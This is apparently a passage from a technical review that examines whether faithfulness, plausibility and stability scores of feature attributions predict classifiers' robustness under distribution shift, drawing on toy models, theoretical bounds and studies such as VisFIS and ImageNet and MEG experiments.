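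Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked that trained networks relied on a shortcut planted in the training data. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to images that a network had assigned to other classes and measured how many switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. Networks counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched, and served as normal controls if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

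They then tested the explanations in three ways. On images with the signal, a shortcut network's heat maps highlighted tags and stripes, but the methods were less effective for background blur. A normal network's heat maps sometimes highlighted the signal too, which would be a false alarm. The third test was whether, on images without the signal, the two networks' explanations differed enough to alert someone who didn't know what to look for. Across their settings, no method gave a conclusive warning.

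This last result is not necessarily a failure of faithfulness. If an X-ray has no tag, a network that usually relies on the tag must use something else, and a perfectly faithful explanation will show whatever it uses. Explanations can reveal a shortcut only on inputs where the classifier uses it, so they also can't reveal it after a shift that removes the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants detect the problem. With the warning, the only kind that helped was concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept such as "stripes", and it helped only for visible signals. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), published the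 same year, was more hopeful. It proposed a score for comparing any type of explainer on unknown shortcuts, and argued that some explanations may be effective at finding them.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare explanation scores on ID and OOD data, researchers need to hold the following fixed, or at least measure how much each one changes:

- The classifier. For one classifier on two data sets, this means the same weights. For a comparison of several classifiers, it means similar ID accuracy and more than one training run of each, with settings such as regularisation strength reported.
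- The attribution method and its settings, including the baseline, the division into regions and the layer. At least one other method should give the same ranking of classifiers.
- The share of the input removed and what replaces it. Removing features in random order on each data set shows how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.
- Starting confidence. Researchers can match inputs by confidence, or report raw and relative drops side by side.
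- The class explained and the mix of right and wrong predictions. OOD data usually contain more errors, and the evidence for a wrong answer may look different from the evidence for a right one.
- The frequency of each class and the size or length of the inputs, since explanations may be more stable for some classes than others, and the top five words are a larger part of a short text than of a long one.
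- The strength of the edits in a stability test, and the set of inputs that survive the filter for unchanged predictions. The share that survives belongs next to the score.
- The presence of any suspected shortcut. Separate scores for inputs with and without it show whether the classifier has changed its behaviour or the shortcut has merely become rarer.

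## Theory: when good explanations could imply robustness, and when they cannot

Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, a true feature t and a shortcut s, and must predict a label y that is either +1 or −1. In training, both numbers always equal y. After a shift, t still equals y but s equals −y. Model A computes the score t + 3s, model B computes 3t + s, and each predicts the sign of its score.

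| | Model A: t + 3s | Model B: 3t + s |
|---|---|---|
| Score in training | 4y | 4y |
| Gradient explanation (t, s) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Training score with the top feature set to 0 | y | y |
| Training score with only the top feature kept | 3y | 3y |
| Score after the shift | −2y | 2y |
| Accuracy after the shift | 0% | 100% |

Both models are linear, so their weights explain them exactly, and the explanation is the same for every input. When the logistic function converts scores to probabilities, both models have a comprehensiveness of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.03. On shifted data, comprehensiveness rises to 0.61 for both, although A is now always wrong and B always right. Swapping the two features turns A into B, so a score that ignores the labels and treats the features alike can't distinguish the models.

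The content of the explanations does distinguish A from B. A's explanation gives the shortcut s three times the weight of the true feature t, and B's does the opposite. But this helps only someone who knows that s will reverse. If t reversed instead, B would always be wrong and A always right. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that anyone using explanations to find real shortcuts must also judge whether the link between feature and label will hold in deployment.

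The size of the shift matters too. If s reversed in only 1% of inputs, A would still be 99% accurate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that models that are almost equally accurate remain so under small shifts, even if they rely on different features.

Since A and B fit the training data equally well, training could produce either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, identical across training runs and free of ties all at once. A faithful ranking puts s first for A and t first for B, so any single ranking without ties is wrong about one of them. Rankings changed with retraining in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP values over many training runs,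 which makes interchangeable features tie. Averaging over A and B gives each feature a weight of 2. That explanation is stable, but it is the same whether the model in use will be 0% or 100% accurate after the shift.

### Steady explanations and steady predictions

A and B also have the same adversarial robustness. For a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x), the nearest input with the opposite prediction lies at a distance of about

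|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where |f(x)| is the *margin* (how far the score is from zero) and ‖∇f(x)‖ is the size of the gradient. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, show that this type of formula is exact if the score is linear all the way to the decision boundary, though they note that real networks usually violate this condition. For A and B the distance is 4/√10, or about 1.26. The shift moves every input by 2, entirely along s, which changes A's score by 6 and B's by only 2. Adversarial robustness measures the worst direction, whereas a shift has a direction of its own.

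The stability of a gradient explanation depends on something else. If the input moves by a small step δ, the gradient changes by about

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H(x)δ

where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The margin doesn't appear, so the explanation can be steady while the prediction is fragile, or the other way round.

The linear score f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has gradient (3, 4) everywhere, so its gradient explanation never changes. But the gradient's size is 5, so at an input where the score is 0.05, a step of just over 0.01 can flip the prediction. In the opposite case, the score f(x) = 5 + sin(10x)/10 always stays between 4.9 and 5.1, so the prediction never changes, but the gradient, cos(10x), can swing from +1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.31. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed a similar effect in neural networks, where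 the explanation can be changed drastically while the output is held constant.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, derive limits for both kinds of change. Let C be the curvature divided by the gradient's size. For small steps, approximately,

relative change in the gradient ≤ C‖δ‖

change in the output ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖∇f(x)‖ (1 + C‖δ‖)

Low curvature tightens both limits, but a steady output also needs a small gradient. In their experiments, reducing curvature alone barely improved accuracy on adversarial images. They call low curvature necessary for robustness, but an upper limit cannot establish that. In the sine example, C is unbounded because the gradient passes through zero, yet the prediction never flips.

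The large swings in the sine example are also specific to gradients. An explanation that compares the score at x with the score at 0 gives sin(10x)/10, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result for SHAP. Suppose that, for nearly all pairs of nearby inputs, the model's outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Then, for most such pairs, the SHAP explanations differ by at most 2√d × L times that distance, where d is the number of features. The share of pairs can be lower for explanations than for outputs because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, where the model may be less smooth.

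With 10,000 pixels, the factor 2√d is 200, so the guarantee is weak for images. It also doesn't account for the margin. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten divides L by ten and makes the SHAP values vary a tenth as much, but the decision boundary stays where it was. Smoothing a model can make both its explanations and its predictions more stable only if the margins don't shrink along with the slopes.

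### When a faithful explanation has to change

Like the explanations of the pneumonia classifier that switches cues between similar images, the unstable explanation in the sine example is correct, because a small increase in x raises the score at some points and lowers it at others. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives a simpler case, in which two inputs differ only in the feature tested at the root of a decision tree. They go down different branches, so their explanations should differ.

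Suppose a decision tree for loans first splits applicants by whether they are under 50, then checks only income for the younger ones and only debt for the older ones. Two applicants aged 49 and 50, alike in everything else, may both get the loan, one because of income and the other because of debt. Giving both the same explanation would make the explanations more stable but wrong for at least one applicant, and splitting the credit between income and debt would be wrong for both. If the bank's debt records later became unreliable, only the older applicants' predictions would be affected, and someone could foresee this from the faithful, unstable explanations but not from the stable ones.

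Zhou and colleagues still see some value in stability, because explanations that vary slowly are easier for people to understand, even when they are wrong. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, would require stable scores only where the model is robust. Even that rule must be applied carefully to the loan tree, because the reason for its prediction changes while the prediction stays the same.

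*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) has a theorem that partly supports this. If an explanation changes much more than the model does between neighbouring inputs, its worst infidelity in that neighbourhood can't fall below a certain level. Removing the excess variation can therefore make the explanation both more stable and more faithful. The theorem gives no reason to remove variation that matches the model's. Removing all variation would leave a constant explanation, which is stable but can't reflect how the model's behaviour changes between inputs.

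A faithful explanation does not guarantee a robust prediction either. A short list of if-then rules is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. But Hsu and colleagues prove that such lists are fragile when features are binary and each rule predicts the majority label of the cases it applies to. If every rule tests a single feature and the first rule predicts "no", an attacker who may flip one feature per input can always raise the error rate, and the guaranteed increase grows with the number of positive cases. For example, the attacker can flip a feature so that the first rule applies to a positive case, and the list then predicts "no".

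### A bound that depends on what the model uses

There is a positive result for models that put little weight on features that shift. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, study a linear score w·z, where z contains features from a pretrained network. They measure *risk*, the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·z)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign. Their bound is

risk after the shift ≤ training risk + C_br + ρ‖w_U‖

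Here w_U is the part of w that acts on unstable features, ρ is the size of the shift in those features, and C_br is the change in risk caused by a different mix of stable features (more large birds, say, when size really does indicate the species). The bound assumes the following:

- Labels are +1 or −1, the score is linear, and the pretrained network stays fixed.
- The feature space splits into stable directions and, at right angles to them, unstable directions. Given the stable part of an input, the probability of each label is the same in every environment.
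- The features have finite mean squares in training, after the shift, and in an intermediate distribution that combines the training labels and stable features with the shifted unstable ones. The shifted data must define that combination wherever training data occur.
- It is possible to match training inputs with inputs from the intermediate distribution that have the same label and stable part, so that the root-mean-square movement along any unstable direction is at most ρ.

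The two-feature example meets all of these conditions. The true feature is stable, so C_br is 0. The shortcut moves by 2, so ρ is 2. The value of w_U is 3 for A and 1 for B.

| Model | Training risk | Bound after the shift | Actual risk after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: t + 3s | 0.02 | 6.02 | 2.13 |
| B: 3t + s | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.13 |
| True feature only: 4t | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The bound ranks the models correctly, but it is loose. Each error has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so a risk of up to 2.02 is compatible with any error rate and can't guarantee B's perfect accuracy. For the model that ignores the shortcut, the bound limits the error rate to 2.6%.

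In a linear model the gradient explanation is w, so w_U is the weight that the explanation gives to unstable features. Faithfulness matters because an unfaithful explanation could show a small w_U when the real one is large. Finding w_U still requires knowing which features are unstable. The bound does not depend on the explanation's stability.

Bai and colleagues estimate the unstable directions from pairs of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as images of the same bird against land and against water, and remove those directions before fitting the classifier. Their guarantee further assumes that each pair's difference is a clean unstable difference plus noise, and that the clean differences together cover every unstable direction. The noise must be independent between pairs, average zero, be equally strong in all directions and rarely take extreme values. The method must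 remove at least as many directions as are unstable, at least one direction must be stable, and a best classifier using only stable directions must exist. The guarantee also applies only to a classifier fitted to the whole training distribution rather than a finite sample.

Under these conditions, and with enough pairs, the extra risk from misjudging the unstable directions falls roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of pairs. Removing more directions than necessary can reduce accuracy by discarding useful information. Removing too few can be much worse, because if the classifier still uses any unstable direction, some shift that satisfies the first two assumptions pushes its error rate towards 100%.

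*From Attribution to Action* (2025) derives a related bound for images, assuming that the label has the same relationship to the object in both domains. The upper bound on how much a model's error can differ between domains is smaller if the model is insensitive to the background, and the paper infers that such a model generalises better. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. If the background stays informative and the object is hard to see, a model that uses the background may still do better after the shift.

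Non-linear models weaken the connection between explanation and bound. Suppose model C computes t + 3g(s), where g rises steeply from −1 to +1 around s = 0 and is flat elsewhere. In training, C's score is 4y, the same as the other models'. Its gradient at every training input is 1 for the true feature and 0 for the shortcut, so the explanation is stable and plausible. After the shift, C's score is −2y, so it misclassifies every input.

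Model C's gradient even passes a formal test of faithfulness. Potyka and colleagues call an attribution *locally qualitatively faithful* if a positive score means that slightly increasing the feature raises the class probability, and a negative score means that it lowers it. A stronger version adds that slightly changing a feature with a score of zero must have no effect. C's gradient satisfies both versions because they concern only small changes, and the shift is large. Potyka and colleagues show that local scores may not hold for larger changes. In their example, a classifier gives x a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−x²)). Increasing x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.50, but increasing it from −0.5 to 1 raises the probability to 0.73, so neither a positive nor a negative score is right for both increases.

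*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that the problem is general. One can fix a function's values on the surface where the data lie and still freely choose its slopes in directions off that surface. In the example, the training data lie on the line t = s, where A, B and C agree, and the shift moves inputs off that line. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) finds that, for the non-parametric models it analyses, penalising gradients on irrelevant features during training protects against larger changes in those features only if the model is smooth enough, and that much smoothing may reduce performance.

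Attributions based on larger changes would reveal model C's reliance on the shortcut. Setting s to 0 lowers its score from 4y to y, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes three times as much to the shortcut as to the true feature. But these methods have no general guarantee either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at tasks that include identifying spurious features. The paper recommends defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. Here, that means reversing s in a few inputs, which flips the predictions of A and C but not B's.

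### Four ways a correlation could arise

If classifiers with higher explanation scores are also more robust, one possible reason is that robustness improves explanations. Etmann and colleagues show that, in a linear model without a constant term, an input of given length is farther from the decision boundary when the gradient lines up more closely with the input. A more robust image classifier would then have a gradient that looks more like the image. This argument concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a linear model's gradient is exact whether or not it looks like anything. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that models selected for robustness to a shift in a shortcut did not necessarily have more faithful explanations.

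Explanations could also improve robustness, but only through training or through people. Computing an explanation after training doesn't change the classifier, so smoothing the heat map can't change the classifier's accuracy. A penalty on attributions during training can change the classifier, and so can a developer who sees a hospital token highlighted and fixes the data. In the two-feature example, such a change could turn A into B, which would change the explanation's content but not its faithfulness.

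A training choice could produce both properties. A penalty on large weights, for example, might make a network smoother and less dependent on a shortcut. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) studied such common causes using 30,000 small image networks, each trained with randomly chosen settings such as the optimiser and the initialisation. The researchers measured how much each setting changed the predictions and the explanations for the same image. They also shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to estimate how much of a setting's effect on explanations bypassed the prediction. This share was higher in the best-performing networks. For Grad-CAM and for gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, it made up most of the effect.

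Karimi and colleagues consider this undesirable, and their ideal reference is an "explanation" that copies the prediction. But a training choice that turns model A into model B changes what a faithful explanation has to show, even though it changes no prediction on the training distribution. Some of the effect that bypasses the prediction may therefore reflect real differences in what the networks use. The study did not measure robustness under shift, and its 30,000 networks share one architecture with fewer than 5,000 parameters.

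Finally, the metric could create the correlation, for example if removal scores depend on a network's confidence or its response to black squares.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness improves explanations | Balance the shortcut across labels in randomly chosen training runs, with no penalty on explanations | OOD accuracy rises and explanation scores rise with it |
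| Explanations improve robustness | In randomly chosen runs, penalise attributions on the shortcut; in others, penalise random features equally strongly | OOD accuracy rises more with the shortcut penalty |
| A training choice produces both | Randomise settings such as weight penalties, and train several networks with each | The correlation appears across settings but disappears among networks with the same settings |
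| The metric creates the link | Leave the classifiers alone and change the replacement value, the confidence scale or the attribution method | The correlation changes or disappears |

Researchers could test every combination of shortcut balance, penalty and training settings in one experiment. Balancing the shortcut changes more about the classifier than its robustness, so better explanation scores in those runs would not be enough to show that robustness was the cause. It would help to compare them with runs that reach similar OOD accuracy another way, such as by training on more varied images.

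The experiment also needs at least two shifted test sets, one that reverses the shortcut and one that keeps it but changes something else, such as the lighting. If the penalty on explanations works by reducing reliance on the shortcut, it should help mainly on the first. Similar gains on both would suggest that the penalty acts as general regularisation.

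## Comparisons across many trained classifiers

A developer could use explanation scores to choose between several trained classifiers, even without knowing why the scores and robustness are correlated. ID accuracy already predicts OOD accuracy on many shifts, so the scores are useful only if they improve on that prediction. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested whether they do, using 100 trained models that answer questions about images.

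### Training on human reasons

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question, such as "How many zebras do you see?", and picks an answer from a fixed list. The model is therefore a classifier with two kinds of input. An object detector first draws boxes around the objects in each image, and the explanations consist of scores for these boxes instead of for pixels.

Ying and colleagues used three data sets that record which parts of the image matter for each question. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA has photographs, with the relevant objects taken from the program that generated the question. For VQA-HAT, people answered questions about blurred photographs and used a mouse to sharpen the parts they needed.

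Ying and colleagues created the distribution shift by changing how common each type of question was. They grouped questions by their first few words. For each group, they randomly chose either the ID or the OOD set to receive 80% of the questions and put the other 20% in the other set. Questions beginning "How many" might be common in training and rare in the OOD test, or the reverse. A model that guesses from the wording of the question should do badly after such a shift. On CLEVR-XAI, a network called UpDn, trained only on the correct answers, scored 71.4% on ID data and 36.8% on OOD data.

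They then added four training objectives based on the human annotations:

- *Sufficiency* rewards the correct answer when the model receives only the important boxes.
- *Uncertainty* rewards an even spread of probability over all answers when it receives only the unimportant boxes.
- *Invariance* penalises attributions on unimportant boxes.
- *Alignment* rewards attributions that resemble the human importance scores.

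With all four, OOD accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose to 43.8% and ID accuracy to 72.8%. Earlier research had found that gains from this kind of training could persist with random annotations, so Ying and colleagues repeated the training with random importance scores. OOD accuracy fell to 33.3%, below that of the network trained only on answers. The same pattern held on GQA (31.8% without annotations, 34.9% with them, 29.9% with random ones) and VQA-HAT (28.8%, 31.2% and 27.5%). LXMERT, a pretrained and much more accurate model, improved only from 73.8% to 74.8% on CLEVR-XAI.

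The improvement therefore depends on the content of the annotations, though not for every objective. In an appendix experiment, Ying and colleagues randomised the annotations for one objective at a time. Random annotations for sufficiency removed the whole gain, leaving OOD accuracy at 36.7%. Random annotations for invariance did not reduce OOD accuracy, which was 44.2%.

The more robust networks had mixed explanation scores. The table gives results for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, with all values multiplied by 100. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human ones. The "Random boxes blanked" control trains the network to answer with random boxes missing and uses no annotations.

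| Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Plausibility | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 34.7 | 47.6 |
| Random boxes blanked | 71.7 | 39.1 | 17.3 | −5.3 | 22.5 |
| Uncertainty only | 71.3 | 38.3 | 8.6 | 73.5 | 41.7 |
| Alignment only | 72.0 | 41.6 | 37.2 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| All four objectives | 72.8 | 43.8 | 22.7 | −0.3 | 29.5 |

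The network with the highest OOD accuracy had less plausible explanations than the ordinary network and much lower comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency score was far better, but blanking random boxes in training improved sufficiency even more, without using any information about which boxes mattered. Much of the improvement in sufficiency probably came from the networks having seen blanked boxes in training, which is a common source of distortion in removal-based scores.

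### Predicting OOD accuracy from ID measurements

To compare models, Ying and colleagues measured every metric except OOD accuracy using ID data. Besides plausibility and faithfulness, they computed three "right for the right reasons" metrics that correspond to the training objectives: the model's accuracy when only the important boxes remain, its confidence when only the unimportant ones remain, and how often its answer stays the same when unimportant boxes are added to the important ones. They fitted statistical models on 90 networks to predict OOD accuracy from these metrics, tested them on 10 others, and repeated this for 10,000 random splits.

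The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy for the held-out networks. The first column is the main experiment. The other three come from the appendix of *VisFIS* and use 45 networks each, 40 for fitting and 5 for testing.

| Measurements used | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, VQA-HAT | UpDn, GQA | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.898 |
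| ID accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| ID accuracy and "right reasons" metrics | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| ID accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| All of them | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.768 |

In the main experiment, adding plausibility and faithfulness to ID accuracy didn't improve the prediction of OOD accuracy, and neither did adding the "right reasons" metrics. The correlation of 0.863 still left about a quarter of the variance in OOD accuracy unexplained, and average confidence, which takes far less compute than any explanation, accounted for some of it. On GQA the explanation scores helped slightly, but confidence helped just as much. Because there were many measurements and few networks, using all the measurements (bottom row) gave the best fit to the networks used for fitting but predicted the held-out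 networks worse than ID accuracy alone in three of the four settings.

Training on human reasons improves OOD accuracy, yet metrics of human-like reasoning do not predict it. The "right reasons" scores suggest why. Accuracy with only the important boxes was 48.8% for the ordinary network, 73.6% after random blanking and 76.7% with all four objectives. Random blanking, which uses no human information, thus produced most of the improvement in this score, whereas most of the gain in OOD accuracy came with human information. The uncertainty objective cut accuracy with only the important boxes to 10.8%, yet OOD accuracy rose slightly. When networks are trained with different objectives, the metric partly reflects which kinds of blanked images each was trained on.

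### Single predictions

Ying and colleagues got a very different result when they compared predictions instead of networks. They took 4 million predictions by the UpDn networks on CLEVR-XAI, sorted them into three groups by how faithful their explanations were, and fitted a curve to each group relating plausibility to the chance of a correct answer. In the most faithful group, the fitted chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

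This is expected if the networks answer correctly when they use the right objects. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong object, the network used that object and its answer is probably wrong, whereas an unfaithful explanation that highlights the wrong object is no evidence either way. Plausibility alone can't distinguish the two cases, and it is a poor substitute for faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness for individual explanations from three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found almost no correlation between them (−0.02 to 0.03).

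The relationship largely disappears in averages over whole networks, where plausibility and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14 ± 0.19. The appendix of *VisFIS* attributes this to differences in faithfulness. In networks with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible explanations were in the least faithful group, and the answers were often correct anyway. In networks with middling average plausibility, 85% of the least plausible explanations were in the most faithful group, and the answers were often wrong. These networks gain accuracy on plausible explanations but lose it on implausible ones, so their average accuracy is much the same as that of the low-plausibility networks.

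The result for single predictions is hard to use in practice because a person must annotate every new image to measure plausibility. An annotator who can say which objects matter for a question can usually also answer it, and could then measure OOD accuracy directly.

### Heat maps of ImageNet networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* The networks were an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of five architectures, plus two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. For each network, they made heat maps with up to nine attribution methods: three based on gradients, two from the Grad-CAM family, and four that alter the image and record the effect.

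They scored the maps in four ways. The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside a box that a person drew around the object, and *weakly supervised localisation* checks whether a box derived from the map overlaps enough with the human-drawn one. Both measure plausibility, since a faithful map would score low if the network used the background. The other two, insertion and deletion, measure faithfulness.

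Adversarially trained networks localised objects better than ordinary ones with the gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with the other six. A researcher who used only input gradients would conclude that robust networks have better explanations, but one who used only Grad-CAM would not.

Under every attribution method, the ordinary networks did better on insertion and the adversarially trained ones did better on deletion. The likely reason is confidence, which averaged 0.78 to 0.90 for the ordinary networks and 0.41 to 0.66 for the others. A network that starts with low confidence will have a small area under both curves, which counts as good for deletion and bad for insertion. Across networks, the rank correlation between mean confidence and mean deletion score was 0.88. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate architecture, came first on deletion and last on both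 localisation tests. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using insertion or deletion to compare networks with different levels of confidence.

No network came first on every measure. One of the two ResNet-50 networks trained on mixed images came closest, with roughly the best results on all four scores except deletion. DenseNet-161 was the most accurate of the five ordinary networks, but its maps did not localise objects best.

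Nourelahi and colleagues report mainly accuracy on adversarial images, although they present the study as a comparison of explanations with OOD accuracy. The ordinary networks scored between 0.01% and 0.51% on these images, the adversarially trained ones between 22% and 42%, and the two trained on mixed images about 70%. Accuracy on adversarial images is a poor substitute for robustness under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and accuracy on images from other domains, such as sketches and silhouettes. The adversarially trained networks in the 2022 study were also 11 to 21 percentage points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images than their counterparts, so the comparison did not hold ID accuracy fixed.

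### Explanations combined with a hypothesis

Explanations have predicted OOD performance better when researchers used them to check for a particular mistake. *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) did this for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. Such models often learn the shortcut of predicting implication whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. "The doctor near the lawyers slept" contains "the lawyers slept" but doesn't imply it. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs with this kind of overlap, on which a model that follows the shortcut does no better than chance.

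Singhal and colleagues expressed the suspected shortcut as a number, which they call a factor. For HANS, one factor compares the attributions of the words that the two sentences share. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs in which swapped words can change the meaning, as in "from the Grand Canyon to California" and "from California to the Grand Canyon". One factor for PAWS is the average attribution on the swapped words. They averaged each factor over ten OOD examples, ranked the models by that average, and counted how often the ranking put a pair of models in the right order. The alternative was to label the ten examples and rank the models by their accuracy on them.

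They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on varying small amounts of out-of-distribution (OOD) data to get models with similar in-distribution accuracy but different OOD accuracy. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method ranked the two models correctly.

| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS, shared word sequence | HANS, shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten labelled examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
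| Factor that matches the shortcut | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Difference between the largest attributions in the two sentences | 65.9 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

The matching factors did slightly better than accuracy and require no OOD labels. The generic factor in the third row did much worse. On PAWS, the less accurate model was nearly always the more confident one, so choosing by confidence would be worse than choosing at random.

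The advantage is less secure than the table suggests. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only ten examples couldn't be sure which factor to trust, and on PAWS a second factor built around the swapped words reached only 76.2%. Fine-tuning on OOD data also directly changes a model's use of the shortcut, which makes the differences unusually easy for these factors to detect. When the models had different architectures, the factors separated them clearly but sometimes ranked them in the wrong order. On PAWS, the factor for shared words ranked ELECTRA below two RoBERTa models in at least 99.6% of samples, though ELECTRA was almost 11 points more accurate than one of them.

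Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, predicted errors by a single model instead of ranking several. Their main model was a RoBERTa trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting words from the passage. They ran it on 500 labelled examples from a new domain and computed LIME or SHAP attributions for each answer. They added up the attributions by word type and location, such as proper nouns in the question, and trained a second classifier on these totals to predict whether the answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the word types without the attributions.

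The attributions helped most on passages to which researchers had added a misleading sentence, where LIME attributions raised the second classifier's accuracy in predicting the model's errors from 63.6% to 70.3%. When the model answered only the quarter of questions that the second classifier rated safest, its F1 score (which measures word overlap with the correct answer) was 92.3, compared with 82.9 without attributions. On two ordinary changes of domain, attributions improved the second classifier's accuracy by only about one point. When trained on the misleading passages and tested on those two domains, the second classifier predicted errors less well than the model's own confidence did. When trained on one of the two ordinary domains and tested on the other, it beat confidence by about one point.

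These methods can succeed where general quality scores fail because they use the attributions of particular features, and models A and B in the two-feature example differ in those attributions. The methods require some knowledge of which features will become unreliable. In Singhal and colleagues' study, that knowledge came from people who knew how the test set was built, and in Ye and Durrett's, it came from 500 labelled examples of the new domain. Faithfulness and plausibility scores averaged over ID data do not provide it.

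### Stability across models

Chien, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift*, compared explanation stability with accuracy in networks that classify MEG recordings, which measure the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The networks used half-second recordings from one person listening to an audiobook to identify which of 39 speech sounds the person was hearing. The validation and test sets contained the same recordings and differed only in scaling. The researchers rescaled the validation set with statistics from the training data and the test set with its own statistics.

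Their explanation was the average size of the gradient at each layer of the network, and their stability score was the correlation between these averages on the two versions of the same recordings. The F1 scores below give each speech sound equal weight. Instance normalisation rescales each recording using its own mean and spread.

| Network | Stability | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
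| Convolutional | 0.55 | 72.0 | 47.5 |
| Convolutional with transformer | 0.47 | 68.0 | 30.7 |
| Convolutional, frequency input | 0.38 | 43.6 | 15.9 |
| Convolutional, instance normalisation | 1.00 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| Convolutional with transformer, instance normalisation | 1.00 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Convolutional, frequency input, instance normalisation | 0.96 | 36.9 | 25.9 |
| MEGConformer (external model, also with instance normalisation) | 1.00 | 65.7 | 64.1 |

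Chien and colleagues conclude that the stability of these explanations is closely associated with generalisation. Stability does track the gap between validation and test scores, which is at least 24 points in the first three rows and at most 11 in the others. But it is a poor predictor of test performance. The frequency network with instance normalisation has a stability of 0.96 and a test score of 25.9, while the plain convolutional network has a stability of 0.55 and a test score of 47.5. The order of the first three rows is also uncertain, because the second network's test score is 4.3 in the paper's text but 30.7 in the table.

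Instance normalisation probably explains most of the association. If the two versions of a recording differ only by a constant shift and scale in each channel, normalising each recording removes the difference. The network then receives almost the same input twice, so its explanations and predictions have to be nearly the same for both versions. Here one design choice produces both stable explanations and robustness, which doesn't suggest that stable explanations would help with a shift that normalisation can't undo.

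The validation and test scores come from averages of 100 recordings of the same sound, while the explanations come from single recordings. No listed network had a test F1 above 4 on single recordings, so the stability scores describe explanations of predictions that were mostly wrong.

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) studied a much larger sample of 170 pretrained vision models, but measured the stability of their internal representations, which is related to explanation stability but distinct from it. He randomly split the features in each model's representation into two halves, used each half to compute the distances between all pairs of images, and correlated the two sets of distances. A high score means that both halves show much the same pattern of similarity between images.

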